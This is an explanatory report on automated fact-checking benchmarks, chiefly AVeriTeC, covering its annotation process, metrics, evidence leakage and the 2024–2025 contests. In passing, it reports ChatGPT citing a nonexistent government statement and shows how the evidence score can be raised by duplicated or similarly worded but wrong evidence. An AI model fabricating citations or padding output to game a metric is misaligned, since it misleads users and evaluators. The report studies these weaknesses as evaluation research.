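# Automated checking of news claims against text, image and video evidence: the main datasets and what their results show

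## What it means for a claim to conflict with evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. A claim here is a statement, with or without an image or video, that can be checked against evidence. Journalists at organizations such as PolitiFact and Snopes do this work by hand, and a single claim can take them several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Since about 2014, computer scientists have built datasets of claims with known verdicts to measure how much of this work software can do.

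Researchers call a genuine image "out-of-context" when the accompanying text misstates what it shows, or where or when it was taken. For example, a post dated 14 May 2024 might show an unaltered photograph of a flooded street with the caption "Cologne this morning", although the photograph was taken in Passau in June 2013.

The claim conflicts with outside sources. River gauges and local newspapers record no flood in Cologne that day, and a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture on the web, finds the photograph in a newspaper from 2013. The gauges show that the flood did not happen, but the 2013 newspaper shows only that the photograph is of something else.

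A text can also conflict with its own image or video. If a caption places a flood in Cologne but a street sign in the photograph names a square in Passau, a careful viewer can spot the conflict without searching for other evidence. Many pictures contain no such clue. Brown water between old houses could be in either city, so a system that only compares the caption with the picture will label them consistent.

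Sources can also conflict with each other. For example, one archive may date a photograph to 2013 and another to 2002, or the fire service may report flooded streets in Cologne while the mayor's office denies it. The checker must then decide which source to trust more or report the disagreement. Some datasets label such cases "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", a verdict that also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by omission.

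A claim can differ from its source without conflicting with it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told their annotators for *FEVER* that a sentence calling the singer Shakira Colombian does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. The right verdict is not enough evidence, the label for a claim that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes.

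### How many claims involve an image or a video

In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 trained raters examine the claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks. The raters counted an image, video or recording as "materially relevant" only if, without it, the claim would become incoherent, lose its evidence or much of its force, or disappear. By that test, about 80% of the claims relied on media, a share that had been largely stable since 2019. The most common trick among the images was to pair a picture, frequently unmodified, with a false statement about what it depicts, as in the Cologne post.

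The 80% figure describes false or misleading claims that fact-checkers chose to write about in English, not misinformation in general. The test also involves judgment, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge. *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023) reports a much lower figure. Of 9,255 claims gathered for AVeriTeC, a dataset of text claims checked against the web, 28.68% contained images, video or audio or needed them for the check. Both groups drew on fact checks with ClaimReview, a markup format that fact-checkers add to their pages, so much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Even by the lower figure, more than a quarter of the claims are beyond what a text-only checker can handle.

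The most common types of misleading image differ between collections. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) used a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, to sort 26,979 posts with images from X, dated January 2021 to January 2026. Users had corrected these posts through Community Notes, the platform's own correction system. The largest group, with over 7,000 posts, had "slanted" images, which support an exaggeration or a pseudoscientific argument, for example. Mismatched images dominated only when the same model sorted a sample of the fact-checked claims from *AMMeBa*. AI-generated images were more common on X, probably because *AMMeBa* stops in November 2023. Human annotators judged only 79.3% of a sample of the model's labels correct, but the difference between the two collections is large. A test made up of miscaptioned photographs is closer to what professional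 fact-checkers work on than to what users correct on X.

### From claim to verdict

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into finding a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. With images and video the claim itself may need digging out of a picture or a soundtrack, and many systems now put explicit questions between the claim and the search. For the Cologne post the work would run as follows:

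1. Extract the claim. "Cologne this morning" becomes "This photograph shows a flooded street in Cologne on 14 May 2024."
2. Form questions. Where and when did someone take the photograph? Did Cologne flood on that date?
3. Retrieve evidence, using the questions as search queries and the photograph for a reverse image search.
4. Judge the claim against the evidence and choose a verdict, here "refuted".
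5. Justify the verdict by explaining how the evidence leads to it, e.g. that the same picture appeared in print eleven years earlier.

An error at any step carries over into the next. If the system drops the date from the claim, it may find evidence of a real flood in Cologne from another year and judge the post supported. The judging step can also require combining facts. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on X alleging that a photograph showed a congresswoman at a terrorist training camp. The retrieved excerpts dated the photograph to 1978 and her birth to 1982, and both dates are needed to refute the post.

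Guo and colleagues recommend the words "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because most systems do not assess whether the evidence is reliable. If the newspaper in the example had printed the wrong year, a system could follow every step correctly and still reach a factually wrong verdict.

Content-only detection judges a post using only its own text, images, sound and account data, whereas evidence-based verification checks a claim against material retrieved from outside the post. Akhtar and colleagues found that work on audio and video mostly relied on content alone; FakeSV, a dataset of short Chinese news videos, is an example. For images and text, *Fact or Fake?* (2026) describes a shift from measuring whether picture and caption fit together toward checking both against evidence. The objection to content-only detection is that style and surface patterns do not reveal a well-presented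 falsehood. The Cologne post, for example, has nothing odd about it.

A post's own content can still help a classifier. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a system called TRENT and trained it on X posts with Community Notes. It compares text with evidence, image with evidence, and text with image. TRENT reached a macro-F1 of 63.1% (the next section explains this score; random guessing would give about 50% here). The score fell to 59.2% without outside evidence and to 58.5% without the comparison of text and image. Retrieval therefore added about four points, and TRENT kept most of its margin over random guessing without it. The test set had only 557 posts, so the four-point gain is a rough estimate.

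### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the answer that is always "refuted"

Accuracy, the share of claims that get the right verdict, is easy to understand but also easy to inflate, because fact-checkers mostly pick false claims to check. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found in *VERITAS* that only about 0.3% of published fact checks yield a claim that is true, in its proper context and not misleading.

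Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each verdict separately. For the verdict "refuted", precision is the share of the system's "refuted" answers that are right, and recall is the share of refuted claims that it correctly identifies. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

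The table below compares two systems, using the label proportions of the AVeriTeC test set of 1,000 claims (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023, *AVERITEC*). One system answers "refuted" every time. The other is a hypothetical system that tries to judge each claim but makes many mistakes.

| Verdict | Claims | F1 if the answer is always "refuted" | Invented system: answers given (of which right) | F1 of the invented system |
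|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 620 | 76.5% | 530 (400) | 69.6% |
| Supported | 255 | 0% | 250 (155) | 61.4% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 63 | 0% | 110 (25) | 28.9% |
| Not enough evidence | 62 | 0% | 110 (25) | 29.1% |
| **Accuracy** | | **62.0%** | | **60.5%** |
| **Macro-F1** | | **19.1%** | | **47.2%** |

The system that checks nothing has the higher accuracy but a much lower macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives a class of 62 claims as much weight as a class of 620, so a few verdicts in a small class can noticeably change the score. If the invented system correctly labelled ten more of the not-enough-evidence claims it had called "refuted", its accuracy would rise by one point and its macro-F1 by about two and a half. Neither score measures whether a system had good grounds for its verdict. Measuring that requires an evidence-conditioned score, which counts a correct verdict only if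 the system's evidence is close enough to what human annotators recorded.

### Claims from Wikipedia and claims from journalists

*FEVER* used such a score in 2018 on a dataset of 185,445 claims, when a few hundred was usual. Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to write short claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators then altered these claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one person or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, searched Wikipedia and marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it.

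A first system retrieved pages and sentences by word overlap and then compared them with the claim. It chose the right verdict for 50.91% of the test claims. When supported and refuted verdicts counted only if the system had also found the right sentences, its score fell to 31.87%. The test set had equal numbers of the three verdicts, so always giving the same answer would have scored 33% on verdicts alone.

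Claims written for a dataset carry traces of how people wrote them. Thorne and colleagues noticed that annotators writing claims for *FEVER* tended to negate sentences by adding "not", and redesigned their interface to discourage this, but the problem persisted. According to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022), Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that negation coincided with the "refuted" label so often that a system given only the claim did as well as one also given the evidence. A system could therefore reach high accuracy on *FEVER* without checking claims against evidence.

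*MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) contains 34,918 real claims from 26 English-language fact-checking websites. It keeps each site's own verdict labels, which number from 2 to 27 per site and include "distorts" and "not the whole story". The evidence for each claim is the top ten Google results for its text. The best system in the paper reached a macro-F1 of 49.2%.

Using real claims avoids the problem of invented negations. But a search for an old claim is quite likely to find the article that debunked it. In *MultiFC*, the fact-checking site Snopes was the second most frequent source of evidence pages, after Wikipedia.

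### Evidence that did not exist yet

Checking a claim with evidence published after it is called temporal leakage. A real checker facing a new claim would not have that evidence. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that more careful searching would not fully solve the problem, because for much misinformation no direct counter-evidence exists until a fact-checker produces it. Their example is the false claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No source had stated that vaccine production would spare sharks, because nobody had a reason to write that. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding the assumption behind it, that the vaccines contained a substance harvested from sharks, and showing that it was false.

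To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 claims. They excluded 25 that did not suit text-based methods. The journalists had found evidence that directly contradicts the claim in only 20 of the other 75 cases. In 49, they first had to establish what the claim was based on, e.g. a satirical article or a misread law. A system that searches only for the content of the claim cannot connect it to that basis. The Cologne post is easier in this respect because the photograph itself links the caption to the 2013 newspaper.

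The same paper requires that a dataset's evidence be sufficient for the verdict and not be leaked. Of the 16 datasets surveyed, ten contained real misinformation, and none of those ten met both requirements. In *MultiFC*, an automatic search for telltale web addresses and phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the false claims. A manual check of 100 claims that the search had not flagged found leaked evidence for 32 of them, so the true share is probably above three quarters.

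Leaks also changed what systems learned. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the PolitiFact part of *MultiFC*. It was right on 59.3% of the test claims with leaked evidence and on 25.9% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 51.9% when it received the claim and the search results, and 51.3% when it received only the search results, so it had learned to recognize a debunking. On the Snopes part, accuracy was again higher with leaks (68.7% against 57.2%), but macro-F1 was slightly lower (30.6% against 33.0%), because most of those claims were false and the model predicted "false" too often.

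Recognizing an existing debunking is useful when an old rumor returns, as Glockner and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not test whether a system can handle a new rumor. Documents published after a claim also do not always reveal whether it is true. In the X dataset of Papadopoulos and colleagues, 49.9% of the retrieved articles appeared after the post, yet restricting TRENT to earlier articles lowered its macro-F1 only from 63.1% to 62.2%. The drop may be small partly because evidence contributed little to that system's performance.

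Filtering documents by date does not remove what a model learned in training. Large language models learn from web text up to a knowledge cutoff, the date after which their training data contain little or nothing. If that text includes test claims or articles that debunk them, the model may recall a verdict instead of working it out. This problem is called contamination. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not rule it out when Google's Gemma 4 beat its predecessor, Gemma 3, by six points on the posts in their test. The newer model may reason better, or its training data may have covered some of the posts or events.

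Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to guard against both problems in AVeriTeC. They restricted annotators to documents from before each claim, and they put the latest claims in the test set so that a model with an earlier cutoff could not have seen them. That protection no longer holds for today's leading models, because the last test claims date from December 2021 and the models' training data run well past that.

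## AVeriTeC: how text claims are checked against the web

AVeriTeC, short for Automated Verification of Textual Claims, contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had examined. Each claim comes with a verdict, questions and answers that support the verdict, a source web page for each answer and a short written justification. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built it because earlier collections of real claims often had insufficient or leaked evidence, or claims that made no sense outside the article they came from.

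### From a fact-check to questions and answers

AVeriTeC started from 8,000 English-language fact-checking articles about claims from 2020 and 2021. These covered every claim from that period that fact-checkers had rated true and a random selection of the rest. Removing 537 duplicates and 802 articles that were no longer online or were behind a paywall left 6,661. Twenty-five annotators, hired through the data company Appen, then worked in five phases, and no annotator saw the same claim twice.

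1. An annotator extracts the main claim from the article and adds the context a stranger would need. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria. The annotator also records who made the claim and when.
2. Another annotator reads the article, breaks its reasoning into questions, answers each one from a web page and chooses a provisional verdict.
3. A new annotator, who does not see the article, reads only the claim, its speaker and date, and the question-answer pairs. This person chooses a verdict and writes the justification.
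4. If the two verdicts differ, someone else revises the questions and answers.
5. A final annotator judges the revised pairs without seeing the article. If the verdicts still differ, the claim is dropped.

About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed the last two phases. The blind check in phase three tests whether the question-answer pairs give enough evidence to reach the verdict. The checker may use only these pairs, so an answer that misstates its source can pass.

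One example in the guidelines is the claim that Joe Biden's lead disappeared in Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania on 11 November 2020. The annotator asked which media organizations projected a Biden win in each state. Nine projected a win in Nevada, nine in Pennsylvania, two in Arizona and none in Georgia. The verdict was "refuted", because many organizations still expected him to win three of the four states.

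Questions must make sense on their own and may not simply ask whether the claim is true. Claims have 2.6 questions on average. Annotators copied 53% of the answers from the source, wrote 26% in their own words and gave 17% as yes or no with an explanation. They marked the remaining 4% of questions as unanswerable.

The annotators could not cite the fact-checking article, but they could use the pages it linked to. They therefore had a finished investigation to guide their search, while a system starts with only the claim. For 29.6% of the test claims, the journalists had also consulted experts or people involved in the story. Their answers may not have been on the web before the article appeared, which is the problem of missing counter-evidence that Glockner and colleagues described.

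Annotators removed predictions, opinions and all claims that needed an image, video or recording to check, so the Cologne post would not qualify. They could keep a quotation from a video if a reader could verify it without watching the video.

### Where the verdicts divide

AVeriTeC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Choosing between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" is partly a matter of judgment. AVeriTeC's guidelines, unlike those of *FEVER*, allow "refuted" for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because there is so much information about her that a link to Canada would have turned up.

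The guidelines take a different approach to the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator who finds no earlier curfew should still choose "not enough evidence", since an old curfew might not be recorded on the web. Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the annotator would expect to find it. Many fact-checking organizations are stricter and rate a claim false when nothing supports it.

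The label "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers both disagreement between sources and true but misleading claims, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) argues that combining both in one label makes it hard to annotate claims consistently.

### Verdict shares, dates and leaks

The dataset is split by date, and the table below gives the share of each verdict in each part. For a contest, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added 1,215 later test claims produced with the same five phases.

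| | Training | Development | Original test | Test claims added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3,068 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,215 |
| End date | 25 Aug 2020 | 31 Oct 2020 | 22 Dec 2021 | 13 Aug 2023 |
| Supported | 27.6% | 24.4% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| Refuted | 56.8% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 66.5% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6.4% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Not enough evidence | 9.2% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 12.1% |

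"Refuted" dominates even though the original team included every claim rated true that it could find.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that the date limit on evidence, enforced through a custom Google search, is only approximate. When annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which may have appeared days later, after other coverage of the claim. Google also sometimes gets a page's publication date wrong.

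About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organization had already checked the same claim. These articles do not all break the date rule, since a real checker could have found them too, but they let a system copy a verdict.

Leaked fact-checking articles can also lower a system's score. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes a contest entry, reports that the system sometimes found a PolitiFact or FactCheck.org article about the claim it was checking. It reached the correct verdict from that article, but the annotators had chosen a different verdict, often "not enough evidence".

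### How often annotators agree

To measure agreement, a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, starting from the question phase. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report two versions of kappa, which define chance agreement differently. Free-marginal kappa (0.619) assumes that a guessing annotator picks each of the four verdicts equally often, so chance agreement is 25%. Fleiss' kappa (0.503) uses the actual frequency of each verdict. Because "refuted" is so common, chance agreement is higher under this definition, and the same observed agreement gives a lower kappa.

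The free-marginal figure implies that the two groups of annotators chose the same verdict for about 71% of the claims (0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75 = 0.71) and disagreed on the other 29%.

This makes high accuracy figures harder to interpret. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists verdict accuracies of 72.4% for InFact and 75.2% for HerO on the development set. These are already close to the rate at which people agree, although that rate was not measured on the same claims. A system that scores much higher may be checking claims better, or it may have learned the habits of these particular annotators.

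### How the evidence score works

AVeriTeC gives credit for a verdict only if the system also provides adequate evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measure how similar a system's question-answer pairs are to the reference evidence, rather than looking for one exact sentence as *FEVER* did, because many web pages state the same fact in different words.

AVeriTeC measures similarity with METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005 to grade machine translation. METEOR matches words in two texts that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. It combines precision and recall, with much more weight on recall, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered or in a different order. Scores range from 0 to 1.

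A system may submit up to ten pairs, so the program must decide which submitted pair to compare with which reference pair. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total. The evidence score is

u = (1 ÷ |Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y) · X(ŷ, y)

Here |Y| is the number of reference pairs, and f(ŷ, y) is the METEOR similarity between a submitted pair ŷ and a reference pair y. X(ŷ, y) is 1 if the two are matched and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all combinations of ŷ and y, and "max" means the program picks the matching that makes the sum largest.

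Suppose a claim has three reference pairs, A, B and C, and a system submits two pairs with these similarities:

| | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted pair 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Submitted pair 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both submitted pairs are most similar to A, but only one of them can be matched to it. Matching pair 1 to A and pair 2 to C gives a total of 0.8. Matching pair 2 to A leaves B or C for pair 1 and gives at most 0.6. The best total is therefore 0.8, with reference B unmatched and adding nothing, and the evidence score is 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.27.

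The recommended threshold is 0.25, so with a score of 0.27 the system gets credit for the claim if its verdict is correct. If it had submitted only pair 1, its evidence score would be 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17, and it would get no credit even for a correct verdict. The AVeriTeC score is the share of all claims for which the evidence reaches the threshold and the verdict is correct.

The formula divides by the number of reference pairs, not submitted pairs, so a system loses points for asking too few questions but not for asking extra ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this because additional questions can be useful, but it also rewards repetition. If the system in the example submitted pair 1 three times, the copies could match A, B and C for a total of 0.8, and the score would rise from 0.17 to 0.27 without any new evidence. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues added two duplicates of each question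 to a simple system's output in a test for the 2024 contest, its evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point.

The threshold is also hard for people to meet. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the question-answer pairs of the two annotator groups, the average evidence score was only 0.22, so one group's typical work would have failed when scored against the other's. A system that wrote questions but answered each with "No answer could be found" still averaged 0.11, half the human score, because its questions shared wording with the reference.

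### The first baseline

The 2023 baseline used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It searched Google with the claim's nouns, verbs and adjectives, and then with questions written by BLOOM, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt introduced each claim with the word "Outrageously" and called for questions that critics would want answered. This hostile tone produced questions more useful for finding counter-evidence.

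The system kept the 100 sentences from the pages it found that shared the most words with the claim. For each sentence, BLOOM wrote a question that the sentence could answer, and the older model BERT selected the three best question-and-sentence pairs. Another copy of BERT labelled each pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. If the pairs included both support and refutation, the system answered "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". If the relevant pairs all supported or all refuted the claim, it gave that verdict, and if none was relevant, it answered "not enough evidence".

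The table compares this system with three others. One had no search, and another, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, wrote its evidence from memory. The third applied the baseline's verdict step to the annotators' question-answer pairs.

| System | Evidence score | AVeriTeC score | Macro-F1 of verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
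| Full baseline | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Verdict step with reference evidence | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

(For the full baseline the paper prints a macro-F1 of 0.23, but its scores for the four verdicts, 0.41, 0.69, 0.10 and 0.16, average 0.34.)

ChatGPT's verdicts were better than the baseline's, but its AVeriTeC score was lower. For example, it correctly labelled a claim about the vitamin content of a cup of dandelion greens as supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. The evidence score does not check answers against the pages a system cites, so it penalizes invented evidence only when the wording differs from the reference.

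Search was a major weakness of the baseline. The team examined 20 development examples by hand and found that the baseline's search results contained useful evidence for only nine. The number rose to 16 when the team used the annotators' questions as search queries, so deciding what to ask was a large part of the difficulty.

The verdict step was also weak. Even with the reference evidence, it was right on only 49% of the claims, while always answering "refuted" would be right on 62%. One reason was the rule for conflicting evidence. BERT often classified a question-answer pair as refuting the claim when it only added context, and one such mistake was enough to change the verdict on a supported claim to "conflicting evidence".

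Later systems did better. The winner of the 2024 contest scored 0.63, against 0.11 for an updated baseline. But the verdict step is still difficult for small models. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open model, on 100 AVeriTeC claims. Given the reference evidence, the model got 65 verdicts right, one fewer than a system that always answers "refuted". It would have got 71 right without an added set of rules that replaced poorly grounded verdicts with "not enough evidence". When it had to find evidence in each claim's large collection of archived web pages, it got 36 right.

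The model made some of the errors because it applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators took this as a refutation, but the model did not, and its stated reason was that the evidence did not address the event itself. In four other cases, the model failed to take a simple step, such as dividing one number by another.

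A larger model did not help in a related experiment. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, mixed the reference evidence for 300 claims with question-answer pairs from other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger model was slightly more accurate when it chose a definite verdict (81% against 75%), but it answered "not enough evidence" far more often. The sample contained extra claims with rare verdicts, so these figures are not comparable with results on the full dataset. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so they do not show what the leading models could do with the same evidence.

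### Is one set of reference evidence fair?

AVeriTeC records one set of question-answer pairs per claim, although many claims can be checked in several ways. Two annotators examined a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One found that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries, and the other found that the average person drank 7.1 liters. Both facts can help compare South Africa with other countries, but they share few words, so their METEOR similarity would be low.

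In other cases, the reasoning differs. In *Ev2R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) discuss a claim that Dr. Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, had advised against wearing masks outdoors in a recent press statement. A checker can show that someone else was speaking or that the statement is wrong. If the annotator did one, a system that does the other may get no credit for a correct verdict.

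Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that their score can penalize valid evidence, but defend it as useful for development. Low scores between human annotators often arose because they used different sources to reach the same verdict or worded equivalent question-answer pairs differently. The baseline's low scores were much more often due to wrong evidence. The score is therefore reasonably good at identifying poor systems. As systems improve, however, more of their low scores will come from valid but different evidence, and the score will become less useful for ranking them.

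The scoring can also reward evidence that contradicts the reference. One claim in the 2024 contest was that a new teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. A system submitted those two figures as its evidence. The reference evidence gave £21,588 and £23,720, contradicting the submitted figure for 2018, but the submission scored highly because its questions and answers were worded so similarly to those in the reference. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that human ratings of evidence from that contest had almost no correlation with the METEOR-based score.

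One remedy is to collect several sets of reference evidence per claim and count the best match. The formula already allows this, but annotators would have to repeat the most laborious phase for every added set, and the added sets would cover only routes that some annotator had thought of. Human judges could handle unexpected routes, and the original paper recommends them as more reliable, but they are too slow and expensive for the constant testing that development requires.

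Akhtar and colleagues propose an automatic alternative, Ev2R, which averages two scores. For the first, a large language model splits the submitted evidence and the reference evidence into single facts. It counts how many submitted facts the reference supports (precision) and how many reference facts the submission supports (recall), and combines the two as F1. For the second, a smaller model reads the claim and the submitted evidence and estimates the probability of the correct verdict.

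Suppose the reference evidence shows that Fauci was not the speaker, while a system's evidence shows that the statement is wrong. The two share no facts, so F1 is 0. If the smaller model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, the final score is the average of the two, 0.45, so the system still gets partial credit for its different evidence. The probability half of the score doesn't test whether the evidence is true, so it would also reward a false document that supported the correct verdict.

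*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), which describes one of the entries, reports that the 2025 contest adopted only the recall part of Ev2R. That part can match a reference fact stated in different words, which METEOR often could not. But it gives no credit for different evidence that leads to the same verdict, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves warn that comparison with a reference may underrate such evidence. The choice of measure can greatly change a system's rank. In the 2025 results that *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reprints, the organizers' baseline came first of seven systems on the old score and tied for last on the new one.

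## The AVeriTeC contests of 2024 and 2025

Schlichtkrull and colleagues opened AVeriTeC to competing teams in 2024. Each team's system had to find evidence and choose a verdict for 2,215 claims, made up of the 1,000 in the original test set and the 1,215 newer ones. The organizers kept the correct verdicts hidden. Of the 21 submissions, 18 beat an updated baseline, which scored 11%. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%.

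The original baseline had depended on paid Google searches, so the organizers supplied a knowledge store, a fixed collection of web documents for each claim. They had ChatGPT write search queries based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers, and saved the pages Google returned. Searches for similar people, places or events added plausible but irrelevant pages. The organizers also added the pages the annotators had cited. The average claim has 955 documents of about 6,100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

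The store made the contest affordable, but it also spared systems part of the search for evidence. In a later check of 20 claims, the organizers found complete evidence for only six by searching Google for the claim itself, but for 19 by using the full set of queries behind the store. A system that uses the store therefore benefits from those queries even if it writes none of its own. The store also lacked usable text for some reference documents. The team Papelo found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the text of at least one was missing or garbled.

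| Rank | Team | Where it searched | Model that chose the verdict | Evidence score | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TUDA_MAI | Knowledge store | GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 2 | HUMANE | Knowledge store | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 3 | CTU AIC | Knowledge store | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Dunamu-ml | Knowledge store | GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Papelo | Google | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.48 |
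| 19 | Baseline | Knowledge store | BERT | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The top four teams had nearly equal evidence scores, so TUDA_MAI probably owed most of its lead to better verdicts.

### One claim through the winning system

TUDA_MAI's system, InFact, used OpenAI's GPT-4o for every step except the search. The organizers' own example is a claim that the US politician Morgan Griffith made in November 2020, that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. InFact's method would treat it like this:

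1. GPT-4o breaks the claim into as many as ten questions, such as how much the country emitted in 2007, how much it emitted in 2017 and whether emissions rose after that.
2. An embedding model turns the questions and the stored documents into lists of numbers, which are close together if the texts have similar meanings. The system retrieves the documents closest to each question.
3. GPT-4o looks for an answer to each question in those documents. The reference evidence gives 7,371 million metric tons for 2007, 6,472 million for 2017 and an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018.
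4. GPT-4o reads all the questions and answers together and chooses a verdict. The annotators chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

The verdict depends on the question about the years after 2017. A system that checked only 2007 and 2017 would find a 12% fall and could reasonably label the claim "supported".

InFact copied its answers from the documents instead of rewording them, which protected it from misreporting a source. For each of the top four teams, the organizers examined 20 cases in which an automatic check had not confirmed that the documents supported the answers. The documents did support the answers in all 20 of InFact's cases, 19 of HUMANE's, 17 of CTU AIC's and 12 of Dunamu-ml's. The errors typically came from taking a passage out of context.

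### What the leading teams had in common

Most of the leading teams wrote questions and searched for the answers, because searching for the claim itself worked less well. Their systems also submitted a lot of evidence, which the scoring rules did not penalize. The top five averaged between 9 and 12 documents per claim, compared with 5.6 for all entries.

Teams commonly searched for evidence with embeddings, often after a first pass with BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They mostly used very large models to decide the verdict. Small models were good enough for writing questions. HUMANE, for example, used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write questions and one with 70 billion to decide the verdict.

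HUMANE's system, HerO, came second without any closed commercial model. As Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) explain in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, a language model first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, and the system then searches for real passages that resemble them. The imaginary articles may get facts wrong, but their wording is likely to resemble that of useful evidence.

Papelo searched in several rounds, so that each question could build on earlier answers. It also stopped its system from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", because the model chose these verdicts too often. This made sense for the contest, where the two verdicts together covered fewer than one claim in six. In a newsroom, though, the system would have no verdict for claims on which it had found too little evidence.

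### How the score compared with human judgment

To test the automatic evidence score, the organizers asked members of 13 teams to rate evidence that other teams had submitted. The raters gave marks from 1 to 5 for several qualities, including coverage (how much of the reference evidence appears in the submission) and relevance to the claim. After removing unusable samples, the organizers had 278 ratings.

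They compared the ratings with the METEOR-based scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance. The coverage figure is more damaging because the score was supposed to measure coverage of the reference evidence.

A submission could gain credit through wording alone, as the duplicated questions and wrong teacher salaries described in the previous section show. Another submission scored highly without providing any information about the claim that new changes to Britain's Highway Code tell drivers to give cyclists five feet when overtaking. The system asked two questions and answered both with "No answer could be found", while the reference evidence gave the actual rule, at least 1.5 meters. Conversely, one system's evidence on the working conditions of foreign journalists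 in China got full marks from its human rater on every quality, but a low automatic score because its answer was much longer than the reference and worded differently.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human raters put the teams in an order similar to the contest ranking, but their figures only partly support this. TUDA_MAI and CTU AIC shared the highest average rating for coverage, 4.1, but second-placed HUMANE averaged 2.8, while last-placed Factors averaged 3.3. About 13 ratings per team are too few to confirm or overturn the ranking. TUDA_MAI's lead over the baseline is so large that it must reflect better verdicts, whatever the faults of the evidence score, but differences of a few points between teams mean little.

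### Fact-checking articles in the knowledge store

During the contest, the organizers discovered that a date-format error had let pages published after the claims into the knowledge store for some of the 1,215 newer claims. These pages included fact-checking articles about the claims themselves, the kind of temporal leakage that AVeriTeC's designers had tried to prevent.

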